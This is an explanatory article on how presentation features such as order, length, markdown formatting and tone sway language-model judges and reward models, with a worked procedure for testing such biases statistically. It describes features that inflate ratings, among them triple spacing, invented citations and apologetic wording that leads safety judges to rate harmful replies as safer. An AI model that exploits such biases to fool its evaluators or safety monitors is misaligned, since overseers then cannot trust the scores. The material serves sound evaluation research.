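# How Presentation Sways Language-Model Judges, and What Passing a Narrow Test Shows

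## How language models are used as judges, and what can distort their ratings

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that scores, compares or classifies text, usually written by another language model. Companies and researchers use these judges to rank chatbots, to steer the training of new models, and to check whether a model gives harmful help when someone asks for it. Judges are fast and cheap, and in the best-known comparison their verdicts matched human verdicts about as often as two people matched each other. But their ratings can also change when the substance of an answer hasn't, for instance because the answer is longer or comes first in the prompt. Part of the score then reflects presentation, which makes it a less reliable measure of the answer's substance.

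### What a judge receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the judge as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the material to evaluate and, if there is one, a reference answer. The function returns a result, which may be a number, a ranking or a category, and often an explanation or advice on improving the text. In practice, the model receives its instructions and all these inputs in a single text prompt, with no separate channels for facts and style.

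One task in MT-Bench, the 80-question test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), is to write an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii. In pointwise judging, the judge receives one post and returns a score, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise judging, it receives two posts and returns a preference for A, B or a tie. In list judging, it ranks several posts, perhaps five, by quality. A judge can also return a label. *AICompanionBench* (2026), for example, tests how well judges sort real conversations between people and AI companions into categories of unsafe interaction.

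The instructions can be short. Zheng and colleagues used fewer than a hundred words in their pointwise prompt. They listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as things to consider, then asked for a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10.

The formats are not quite interchangeable, even though two scores imply a preference and enough preferences imply a ranking. Li and colleagues point out that a judge can give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, and still fail to pick A when it sees the two together. It can also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Pairwise judging can require many comparisons. Comparing every pair among 10 models takes 45 match-ups per question, and among 100 models it takes 4,950. Pointwise scoring avoids that growth, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may drift when someone replaces the judge model. The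 formats also differ in their bundle, meaning the set of items, evidence or criteria in one prompt to the judge, which is small in pointwise judging and large in list judging.

### Why judges replaced much human grading

Open-ended answers are hard to grade by machine. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so they help little when a question has many good answers. People can grade such answers, but slowly. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that non-expert graders took about five hours each to score 47 school essays, at a cost of $300 per grader. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored the same number in ten seconds for about 19 cents. Its scores were also closer to the experts' on average, by 3 percentage points of the scale. On 48 biology answers,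 the model cost 16 cents against $240 for human grading, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the human graders'. The accuracy comparison is only a pilot because each task had just three human graders. The cost difference is more certain, and would still be about four-hundredfold at the lower pay rates of crowd-work platforms.

Early evidence on the quality of language models' verdicts was encouraging. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six chatbots. GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with the human ones 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures leave out ties, and the researchers counted as a tie every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. For the first turn of each conversation, the 85% covers 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties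 included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans. GPT-4 still agrees with people at least as often as they agree with each other, but the 85% figure excludes some of the cases in which presentation decided the outcome.

### Where the verdicts go

Leaderboards were an early use of language-model judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes one built on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 replaced the users and compared each model's output with a baseline answer from another version of GPT-4. The practice has since spread. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* documents a widely cited ranking of models. At least four of the ranking's nine component tests use a language model in the scoring, and those four carry 45% of the weight. In one test, the model only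 checks whether an answer equals the known solution, which leaves little room for style to affect the score. Style can affect scores much more in another test, where judges compare two business deliverables for depth of analysis.

Developers also use judges in training. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that judges supply rewards, the numerical signal that training pushes a model to increase, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists alignment from preferences among the main uses of judges. Reward models are closely related to judges. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that a reward model scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one. A distortion does more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because if the reward is too high for long or confident answers, training will produce more of them.

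The third use is safety evaluation. A tester sends a model harmful requests, and a judge decides which replies give real help. HarmBench, one of the collections of requests that Dev and colleagues used, covers harms including cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. Their judge rated each reply from 0 (no compliance) to 3 (full compliance). There was little early evidence for judges in this role. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study "largely neglects safety" and expected the method to work for safety with a modified prompt. Three years later, *AICompanionBench* still found that most studies of judges in safety work covered a single narrow task and used only one language model, typically to demonstrate a method rather than to test the judge's reliability.

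### When presentation is irrelevant

Educational testers had a name for this problem long before anyone used language models as judges. They call the quality they want to measure the construct. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes construct-irrelevant variance, which is consistent differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. A history test written in needlessly hard prose gives poor readers scores that are too low for what they know, while a question whose format reveals the answer produces scores that are too high. Graders can introduce the same fault. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint manual from three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), gives the example of handwriting, which has no bearing on an essay's content but may sway the person marking it.

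Here, a presentation feature is a property of how material is shown, such as layout, length, tone, voice or order, that should not affect the rating in question. Whether a feature is irrelevant therefore depends on what is being rated. Headings and bullet points should count towards a score for readability but not one for factual accuracy. In Messick's example from mathematics, skill in explaining ideas is arguably a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability to do and communicate mathematics.

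The essay rubric that Dev and colleagues used gives credit for apt vocabulary and varied sentences, as a writing test should, so word choice is part of what the test measures. Under their rubric for harmful replies, a warning or caveat does not excuse a response that otherwise carries out the request, so a polite disclaimer counts as presentation. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a test of office work such as memos and spreadsheets, has separate comparisons for professional presentation and quality of analysis, and a checklist for whether the work meets the task's requirements.

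Many prompts are less clear about what should affect the rating. The pairwise prompt from Zheng and colleagues lists level of detail as a criterion but also instructs the judge not to let length influence it. Longer answers often contain more detail, so a judge that favours them is not necessarily wrong. To isolate the effect of presentation, a researcher needs matched versions of a text that state the same facts and differ in one presentation feature.

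Producing them takes care. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts edits by whether they change the correct verdict, which can't be judged from the size of the edit. Rewriting a whole paragraph may leave the correct verdict unchanged, while changing a single word, such as "some patients" to "all patients", may reverse it. Removing a hedge can also change the correct verdict. Changing "the drug may help" to "the drug helps" makes the claim stronger, even though it may look like a change of tone, so a judge of scientific accuracy should respond to it.

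Not every scoring system fails on this count. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) applied the testing concept to an LLM-based system that scores short written answers about how to act in a given situation. Meaningless padding, spelling errors and the sophistication of the writing had little effect on its scores.

### The first named biases

Zheng and colleagues introduced most of the terms used in the early literature, including position bias (favouring an answer because of where it appears), verbosity bias (favouring longer answers) and self-enhancement bias (favouring the judge's own output). Their judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, all now several generations old.

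"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which gave pairs of answers of similar quality, and showing the judge each pair in both orders. To test for length bias, it took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list before the original, which made each answer longer without adding information.

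| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |

The prompt in the order test explicitly told the judges to avoid position bias, but the instruction was not enough to prevent it. When the researchers renamed the two assistants, Claude-v1 consistently chose the first answer in only 11.2% of cases and the second in 28.7%, which suggests that some of its apparent position bias had been a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4 changed its verdict on 35% of the pairs, but the test was hard, and people too would struggle to separate some of them. How much of such a flip rate comes from order depends on the noise floor, the share of verdicts that change when the judge sees exactly the same input again.

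The evidence for self-preference was weaker. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when humans were, and Claude-v1's answers won 25% more often when Claude-v1 was the judge. GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers. Zheng and colleagues drew no firm conclusion because they had little data and the differences were small. They added that a controlled study would be hard to run because they could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

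The list of known biases then grew quickly. Ye and colleagues identified twelve and built an automatic test in which a language model alters an answer or the instructions and the researchers check whether the judge's verdict changes. One alteration adds an invented book citation to an answer, and another adds a line saying that 90% of people prefer one of the candidate answers. Some of the biases concern substance rather than presentation, such as overlooking a logical error because the final result is right.

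People show some of the same weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. High agreement between a judge and human raters therefore cannot rule out a presentation effect, since both may share it.

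These early figures are a poor guide to current judges. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of 21 judges that found a negligible preference for length. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) report that model rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy when there is a correct answer to check against. This is reassuring for leaderboards, where errors on individual answers can cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but less so for a safety test, where one wrong verdict may hide the only dangerous reply.

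### A judge that passes and a model that passes

A stability test evaluates the judge, which passes if its ratings stay the same across matched versions. A safety test uses the judge to evaluate a model's outputs, and the model passes if the judge records no failure. This outcome is called a clean result.

Suppose a laboratory sends a model 200 harmful requests and the judge marks all 200 replies as safe. The laboratory then rewrites the replies in a different tone, and the judge again marks them all as safe. The model appears safe and the judge has passed a stability test, but a judge that marked every text as safe would have produced the same results. Chen and colleagues therefore also require a judge's verdict to change when an edit changes the correct answer. Stability does not establish the corresponding quantity for safety work, judge sensitivity, which is the share of unsafe outputs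 that the judge marks as unsafe.

Even a highly sensitive judge can rate only the replies that the test draws out. Messick names this threat alongside irrelevant variance and calls it construct underrepresentation, meaning that the assessment leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. A test of 200 single-message requests for help with cybercrime, all in English, could miss a model that first complies in the tenth message of a conversation.

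## Testing whether presentation alone moves a rating

To find out whether presentation alone moves a rating, a tester changes one presentation feature, leaves the facts as they are, and compares the judge's verdicts before and after. The comparison can mislead in two ways. The edit may have changed more than the chosen feature, or the judge may have changed its verdict simply because it ran a second time. Most of the procedure exists to rule out these two explanations:

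1. Choose the presentation features to test.
2. Make matched versions of each text.
3. Check that the versions state the same facts and differ only in the chosen feature.
4. Run the judge again on identical inputs to measure the noise floor.
5. Compare the verdicts on the matched versions pair by pair.
6. Report the size and direction of the change, its uncertainty, and how many features the test covered.

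Suppose a company has 300 reports in which AI agents describe work they have done, and a judge marks each report as safe or unsafe. The company wants to know whether the verdicts would change if the agents used headings and bullet points instead of plain paragraphs.

### Choosing the features

The simplest approach is to test for a fixed list of biases, such as the twelve that Ye and colleagues studied. Every judge then takes the same tests, so the results are comparable, and the tester knows the number of comparisons in advance. But a fixed list can't reveal a bias that nobody has thought of. Two methods from 2026 search for new biases automatically.

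Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for features that a reward model favors and a stronger judge disfavors. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a well-known benchmark of reward models. They wrote 20 topics, such as requests for the assistant's opinion on political events, and a language model generated user prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then read several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposed features more common in the high-scoring ones. They did not tell this model that they were looking for biases, because it might then have listed ones already known.

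The researchers next tested each proposed feature by having a model add it to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. They measured how much the reward rose on average and how often Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stronger judge, preferred the version with the feature. They kept the features that best combined a large rise in reward with a low preference from the judge, asked a language model for variations on them, and repeated the cycle.

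In one case, the search found by accident that the reward model gave higher rewards to text with triple spaces between words. A sampled answer contained a typo, so the search first proposed "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward. A variation, repeated words, lowered it further. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised the reward, and the one after that was triple spacing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never preferred the triple-spaced version.

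Seventeen candidates passed statistical validation on new prompts, and the researchers then tested them on another set of unused prompts. For 10 of the 17, the reward model significantly favoured the feature and the judge significantly disfavoured it. The other seven failed to meet one or both of these conditions. The final threshold was stricter, which explains some of the losses. A search through hundreds of candidates will also produce some that look good by luck, and identifying them requires fresh data.

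Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, worked from judges' mistakes instead of their scores. They started with seven known biases and a set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. A large "teacher" model rewrote each worse answer to appeal to one of the biases, chosen at random. The judge under test then picked an answer and explained its choice. When it picked the worse one, the researchers asked it to elaborate on its reasoning, and the teacher model read the elaboration and named the bias behind the mistake.

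After merging duplicates, they tested each candidate bias on JudgeBench, where one answer in every pair is objectively correct. The teacher model rewrote all the incorrect answers to appeal to that bias, and they kept the bias if the judge's error rate rose. Up to four rounds produced between 14 and 48 biases per judge. Across seven judges, error rates averaged 6.9 percentage points higher with the new biases.

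An average rise that large is unlikely to be luck, but the number of biases is less reliable. The method accepted a candidate after any increase, even one extra error in about 600 pairs, so a candidate with no systematic effect could pass about half the time. The method also depends on the judge's explanations, which may leave out what swayed the judge. Ye and colleagues found that judges named fake references as a reason for their choice, but gave higher scores to refined answers without mentioning the refinement. A search through explanations could find the first bias but miss the second. The search by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses scores, but its first proposals can only describe features that already occur in some sampled answers.

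Discovery is therefore a good way to add features to the list, but each new feature still needs the same test as the others, on texts that weren't used to find it.

### Making matched versions

A tester can insert something fixed, edit by hand, or have a language model do the rewriting.

Fixed insertions give the most control. A short script can put three spaces between all the words in a text or add "Hope this helps!" to the end, and a second script can confirm that nothing else has changed. But many changes, such as turning a blunt report into a warm one, can't be made by inserting a fixed string, and an insertion that suits one text may read oddly in another.

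People can make subtler edits, and they notice when a sentence stops making sense. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier benchmark that used restaurant reviews edited by people, for example to change whether a reviewer liked the ambiance. But hand editing is slow, and two editors may disagree about what "warmer" means.

Most recent studies use a language model to do the rewriting, largely because it is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite its own versions. But a language model often changes more than it should. It may fix spelling, smooth out clumsy sentences or drop a qualification, even when told to change only the feature being tested.

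Testers should separate edits that preserve content from edits that add a claim. Changing a report from paragraphs to bullet points preserves its content if all the statements survive, but an invented citation adds the claim that a published book supports the text. A judge that can't look up the book might reasonably give that claim some weight. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made this distinction in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a study of everyday dilemmas posted on Reddit. Retelling a story in the third person left the dilemma unchanged, whereas adding "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" gave the judge new evidence about the narrator, so a different verdict could be reasonable.

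The automated searches often find features that change more than presentation. Of the 10 features that Wang and colleagues confirmed, only triple spacing leaves the words of the answer unchanged. The others add something, such as a quotation attributed to an official, a claim that the assistant learns continuously, or advice to see a mental health professional. A reward model that overvalues these additions has a real fault, but not one caused by presentation alone.

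### Rewriting both versions

Reber and colleagues showed how an imperfect rewrite can make an effect appear where there is none. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect a reward model's score, so the true effect of starting with a vowel was close to zero.

In one example, a review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. A tester who compared the original with the rewrite would conclude that the vowel had lowered the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6, because the spelling was correct in both rewrites.

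This is the idea behind RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), which compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, rather than with the original. The first rewrite removes the feature if the original has it and adds it if not, and the second reverses that change. The tester subtracts the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it, then averages the differences over all the texts. Both versions have been through the rewriting model, so its habits should affect them equally. In the vowel experiment, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

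The correction assumes that the rewriting model's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. The vowel experiment fits both assumptions well because GPT-4o fixed typos almost every time, but other features may not. For example, turning paragraphs into bullet points can remove words such as "because" and "although", and a model that turns the bullets back into paragraphs has to guess how the statements were connected. Double rewriting would not cancel this side effect, because it depends on the direction of the rewrite.

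The company could have a model convert each of the 300 reports to bullet points and then back to paragraphs, and have the judge rate both rewrites. It should also have the judge rate the originals. If the verdicts on the originals differ from those on the paragraph rewrites by more than the noise floor, rewriting affects the verdicts separately from any effect of the bullet points.

Wang and colleagues also define their pairs as two rewrites, one with the feature and one without. In practice they mostly used the original as the version without it, because few originals had the feature and doing so saved money. That brings back the risk from the vowel experiment. They reduced it by telling the rewriting model to leave existing mistakes alone and by using models from three companies in the final tests. Across individual texts, the reward changes from any two of these models correlated at only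 about 0.5. The choice of rewriting model therefore matters a good deal for a single text, and a finding is more credible when it holds for all three.

### Checking that the facts survived

Some checks on the rewrites can be automated. Wang and colleagues had a language model confirm that each rewrite contained the intended feature. For 16 of the 17 features, over 90% of the rewrites did, but for the other, long bullets in place of short ones, only 77% did. They also gave a model pairs of texts without naming the feature and asked what had changed. In most cases its answer matched the intended feature. This test helps detect large side effects, because they would lead the model to give a different answer. However, GPT-5 mini did some of both the rewriting and the checking, and a model may overlook the kind of change it tends to make.

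Lai and colleagues checked whether their rewrites had turned incorrect answers into correct ones. Using a language model to compare the answers, they found that 6.6% of the supposedly incorrect ones matched the correct answer before rewriting and 8.5% did afterwards. This increase is much smaller than most of the increases in error rate, so altered answers can't account for the main result.

Their check on length was less reassuring. On a second benchmark, rewriting raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it also made the answers about a third longer. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. For a Mistral judge, the three figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Most of the increase disappeared, but Lai and colleagues conclude that length was not the main cause of it because the error rate stayed above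 its starting point. Cutting off the end of an answer removes content as well as length, so this check can't separate their effects. A better approach is to control length while making the versions.

Human checkers are most useful for comparing facts. Two people should read each pair independently, list what each version states, and mark anything that is missing, new, stronger or weaker in one of them, including lost or added hedges. A third person can settle disagreements. Checkers should not know how the judge voted, because they may look harder for a reason if they know the verdict changed.

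Checking every pair is rarely practical. For example, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people audit 100 of nearly 30,000 rewrites. Even when a random sample of 100 contains no altered facts, as many as about 3% of all the rewrites could have them, which matters when the effect under study is only a few points.

Verdicts are also more likely to change on altered pairs. Lai and colleagues saw this when they built a harder version of JudgeBench. They made 6,200 rewritten pairs and kept the 1,341 that a strong judge got wrong in both orders. Four trained annotators then reviewed these, with at least two on each pair, and removed 163 (12%) because the two answers were equivalent. The judge had not made a mistake on those pairs, since neither answer was worse.

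The company with 300 reports could therefore have people read every pair whose verdict changed, mixed with an equal number whose verdict did not. If altered facts appear mostly in the pairs whose verdict changed, the flip rate overstates the effect of style.

### Repeating identical inputs

Judges don't always give the same verdict on the same input, which can look like bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* ran each judge twice on identical inputs, as well as on the altered ones. GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.4% of its verdicts when the input was identical and 14.2% when it was told which models had written the answers. Without the repeat runs, the 14.2% would have looked like an effect of the names. When a line in the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, GPT-4-Turbo changed 36.2% of its verdicts.

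That study set the judges' temperature, which controls how random their word choice is, to 0.7. Setting it to zero usually reduces conflicting verdicts but doesn't eliminate them, although many researchers use that setting and assume the judge will give the same verdict every time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate on identical inputs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

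Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured the remaining noise on a larger scale, with four judges at temperature zero and ten runs on each input. In pairwise comparisons, the flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The noise probably comes from how cloud providers process requests, for instance from tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests share the batch, but the study did not test this.

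The noise floor depends on the texts as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 2.9% in a pilot that compared answers from two Gemini models, but only 0.13% in the main study, which compared ten newer models with an old version of GPT-4. The output format also changed between the two, but most of the gap is more likely due to the pilot's answers being more closely matched. A tester should therefore measure the noise floor with the same texts, prompt and settings as the main test.

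Repeat runs can make a judge look more stable than it is, because a provider may store a response and return it when the same request arrives again. *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes a version of the repeat test that adds a random string to the prompt so that no two requests are identical. It reports that frontier judges changed 2–9% of their verdicts in its repeat tests.

A judge whose verdicts barely vary between identical runs can still be swayed by presentation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 14 judges on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with an agreement score of 0.992 out of 1 across identical runs, but it was repeating order-dependent choices: it changed its verdict on 18.9% of the pairs when the two answers swapped places. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but changed its verdict on only 3.5% of the pairs.

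### Counting disagreement on the same basis

The noise floor is only useful if it measures disagreement the same way as the main test. Suppose a judge marks a report as safe in 90% of runs. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, because there is a 9% chance of safe then unsafe and a 9% chance of the reverse. The chance of at least one disagreement rises to 27% with three runs and 65% with ten. The judge is equally noisy in all three cases, but more runs create more chances for disagreement.

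In Ayyagari's first pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave at least one dissenting verdict on 20% of the questions over ten runs, but the average pair of runs disagreed on only 6.4%. A tester who compares one run on the original with one run on the restyled version needs the 6.4% figure as a baseline. Against the 20% figure, an effect that changed 15% of verdicts would seem to be within the noise.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva defined their noise floor as the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs were not unanimous, which averaged 8.3%. For verdicts with two options, this figure is always one and a half times the share on which two runs disagree. Their verdicts had five options, so the same conversion gives only a rough two-run figure of 5.5%. The matching noise floor is probably lower still, because they compared the verdict on each edited text with the majority verdict from the three original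 runs, and a majority is steadier than a single run. Small edits, such as changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is probably a little above the noise floor on a like-for-like basis, although the researchers describe the changes as largely within the noise.

The share of texts that the feature affected may be larger than the flip rate minus the noise floor. Let *p* be the chance that the judge marks a report as safe in its original form and *q* the chance after restyling. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) on the original and 2*q*(1 − *q*) on the restyled version. A run on the original and a run on the restyled version disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two noise floors from this leaves (*p* − *q*)².

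If restyling a report is certain to flip its verdict, the excess for that report is 1. If restyling changes the chance of a safe verdict by 0.5, for example from 0.25 to 0.75, the excess is only 0.25. An average excess of 7 percentage points could mean that restyling reversed the verdict on 7% of the reports, or that it changed the chance of a safe verdict by 0.5 on 28% of them. The calculation also needs repeat runs on both versions, because restyling may make the judge more or less consistent.

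### Comparing in pairs

Suppose the two identical runs on the 300 reports disagreed on 9, so the noise floor is 3%. After restyling, the judge changed its verdict on 30, so the flip rate is 10%. The gap is 7 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 11 points even if none of the 9 unstable reports is among the 30. So restyling changed more verdicts than repeating the run did.

The company also needs the signed bias, because the flip rate doesn't show which way the ratings moved. The signed bias is how often the judge favoured the restyled version minus how often it favoured the original. If 24 of 300 reports went from unsafe to safe and 6 went from safe to unsafe, the signed bias is 8% minus 2%, or 6 percentage points towards safe.

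The exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. It ignores the 270 reports whose verdict stayed the same. If restyling made no difference, each of the 30 changes would be equally likely to go either way. Thirty fair coin tosses split 24 to 6, or more unevenly, about 0.14% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.0014. Random noise in the verdicts doesn't invalidate the test, because noise is equally likely to change a verdict in either direction when restyling has no effect.

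| | 24 towards safe, 6 towards unsafe | 15 each way |
|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 3% | 3% |
| Flip rate | 10% | 10% |
| Signed bias | 6 points towards safe | 0 points |
| 95% interval for the signed bias | 2.5 to 9.5 points | −3.6 to 3.6 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.001 | 1 |

In the second case, the average rating stays the same, but restyling changes as many individual verdicts as in the first, and 15 reports the judge had marked unsafe now pass. The interval also allows an overall shift of up to 3.6 points in either direction, so the p-value of 1 doesn't establish that there is none.

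Keeping the pairs together makes the test much more precise. Reports differ far more from one another than from their own restyled versions, and pairing removes the differences between reports from the comparison. Suppose the judge marked 150 of the 300 original reports as safe and 168 of the restyled ones. If the company treated these as two unrelated groups, the difference would still be 6 points, but the interval would run from −2 to 14, so the company could not rule out chance.

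In pairwise judging, the judge can see both versions side by side, in both orders, and the signed bias is the share of comparisons the altered version wins minus the share it loses. Some studies instead report a win rate, which counts each tie as half a win. Doubling the win rate and subtracting one gives the signed bias, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's win rate of 0.03 for triple spacing is a signed bias of −94 points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use an index that divides the net change by the number of changes in either direction. For the 24 and 6 reports, it would be 0.6. This index measures how lopsided the changes are but not how common they are, so a feature that moved just three verdicts, all the same way, would get the maximum of 1.

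Numerical scores need slightly different measures. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report the share of scores that changed and the average size of the change, regardless of direction. When they listed the scoring criteria from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o changed 23.6% of its scores on one benchmark, and the average change over all the scores was 0.29 points. The changed scores therefore moved by about 1.2 points on average, and most moved by a single point. A tester also needs the average signed difference, to see whether scores rose or fell overall. Li, Dou and colleagues set the temperature to zero and reported no repeat runs, so it's unclear how many of those scores would have changed without the reordering.

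### Testing many features and reporting the result

A company that tests 12 features with no effect and accepts every p-value below 0.05 has about a 46% chance of at least one false positive. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The corrected p-value for the 300 reports stays below 0.05 with 12 features (about 0.017) but not with 40 (about 0.057). Wang and colleagues multiplied by the number of features that entered the validation stage. They thought this might be too strict, but cared more about avoiding false positives. In an automated search, the count should include every feature tested on the data behind the p-value, not just those that looked promising.

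If the company makes five restyled versions of each report, it has 1,500 pairs but only 300 separate reports, and an interval calculated as if all 1,500 were independent will be too narrow. Resampling whole reports solves this. A program draws 300 reports at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the versions of each report together, and calculates the signed bias. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Ayyagari used a similar method for leaderboards, with 20,000 resamples that varied both the questions and the judge's runs.

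A report of the test should then include:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and whether stored responses could have affected the repeat runs
- how the tester made the matched versions, how many human checkers examined, and how many they rejected
- the noise floor and the flip rate, counted on the same basis
- the signed bias with its interval, and the number of changes in each direction
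- the number of features tested, including those with no apparent effect

The tester should also report the number of missing verdicts for each version of a text. If restyled texts cause more of them than the originals do, leaving out those responses can hide an effect or create a false one. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses contained no readable verdict, mostly because the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Requiring a set output format almost eliminated the problem.

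## Formatting, length and tone

When two answers have the same content, most judges prefer the one with headings and bullet points, often by a wide margin. Length has a less consistent effect, with some judges favouring longer answers and others close to neutral. A confident or emotional tone sways recent general-purpose models less than it sways older or specialised ones. Apologetic wording and a storytelling style have led several judges to rate harmful replies as safer, though most of the judges in those tests are now old.

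### Headings and bullet points

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured how formatting affected five judges as part of a comparison of remedies. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. It wrote each answer twice with the same content, once in plain prose and once in markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and bullet points. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could choose either answer or call a tie.

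The table shows signed bias on a scale from −1 to +1, towards markdown in one set of pairs and towards the longer answer in another.

| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

If Gemini 2.5 Pro called no ties, its +0.76 means that it chose markdown 88% of the time and prose 12%.

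By comparison, position had almost no effect when Soumik showed the judges two identical answers. No judge favoured either position by more than 0.04. Identical answers are an easy case, though, because a judge can recognise them and call a tie. On 400 pairs of different answers from MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on about a tenth of the pairs when the answers swapped places.

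People may find formatted answers easier to read, in which case the judges' preference would match what users want. To test this, Soumik and a second annotator compared the answers in 30 of the pairs. Soumik excluded a third annotator, who had chosen the first answer every time. The remaining two annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, close to the human rate.

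The gap at the upper end is too large to be luck, but the human figure is imprecise. It rests on only 60 verdicts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 68%. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance. They also saw formatted text, whereas a language model reads the raw symbols, such as the asterisks around a bold word.

The preference for markdown was strongest on technical subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics and factual questions, but had no preference on creative writing. GPT-4o's small overall figure averages preferences in both directions, from +0.40 on factual questions to −0.45 on creative writing. Each of these subject figures is based on only ten questions.

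Headings and code blocks are more useful in a technical answer than in a story, so some of this preference may be reasonable. The judges' minimal prompt gave no criteria, leaving open whether readability should count.

### Length

Soumik tested the effect of length by pairing 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, with expanded versions averaging 178. The expanded versions were supposed to elaborate without adding new facts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured them less strongly. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers, but its score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts, so it may be chance.

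These figures depend on checking which answer was longer, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the model's attempted expansion was shorter than the original. An earlier version of the analysis confused length with position, and Soumik's summary still claims that all five judges preferred concise answers, which contradicts the corrected figures.

Soumik tested whether the judges preferred longer answers when the extra length added content, by cutting copies of 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. The judges chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that favoured any longer text would also do well on this test, so the result is most informative for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which detected missing content without favouring length in general.

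### Adding a feature to the worse answer

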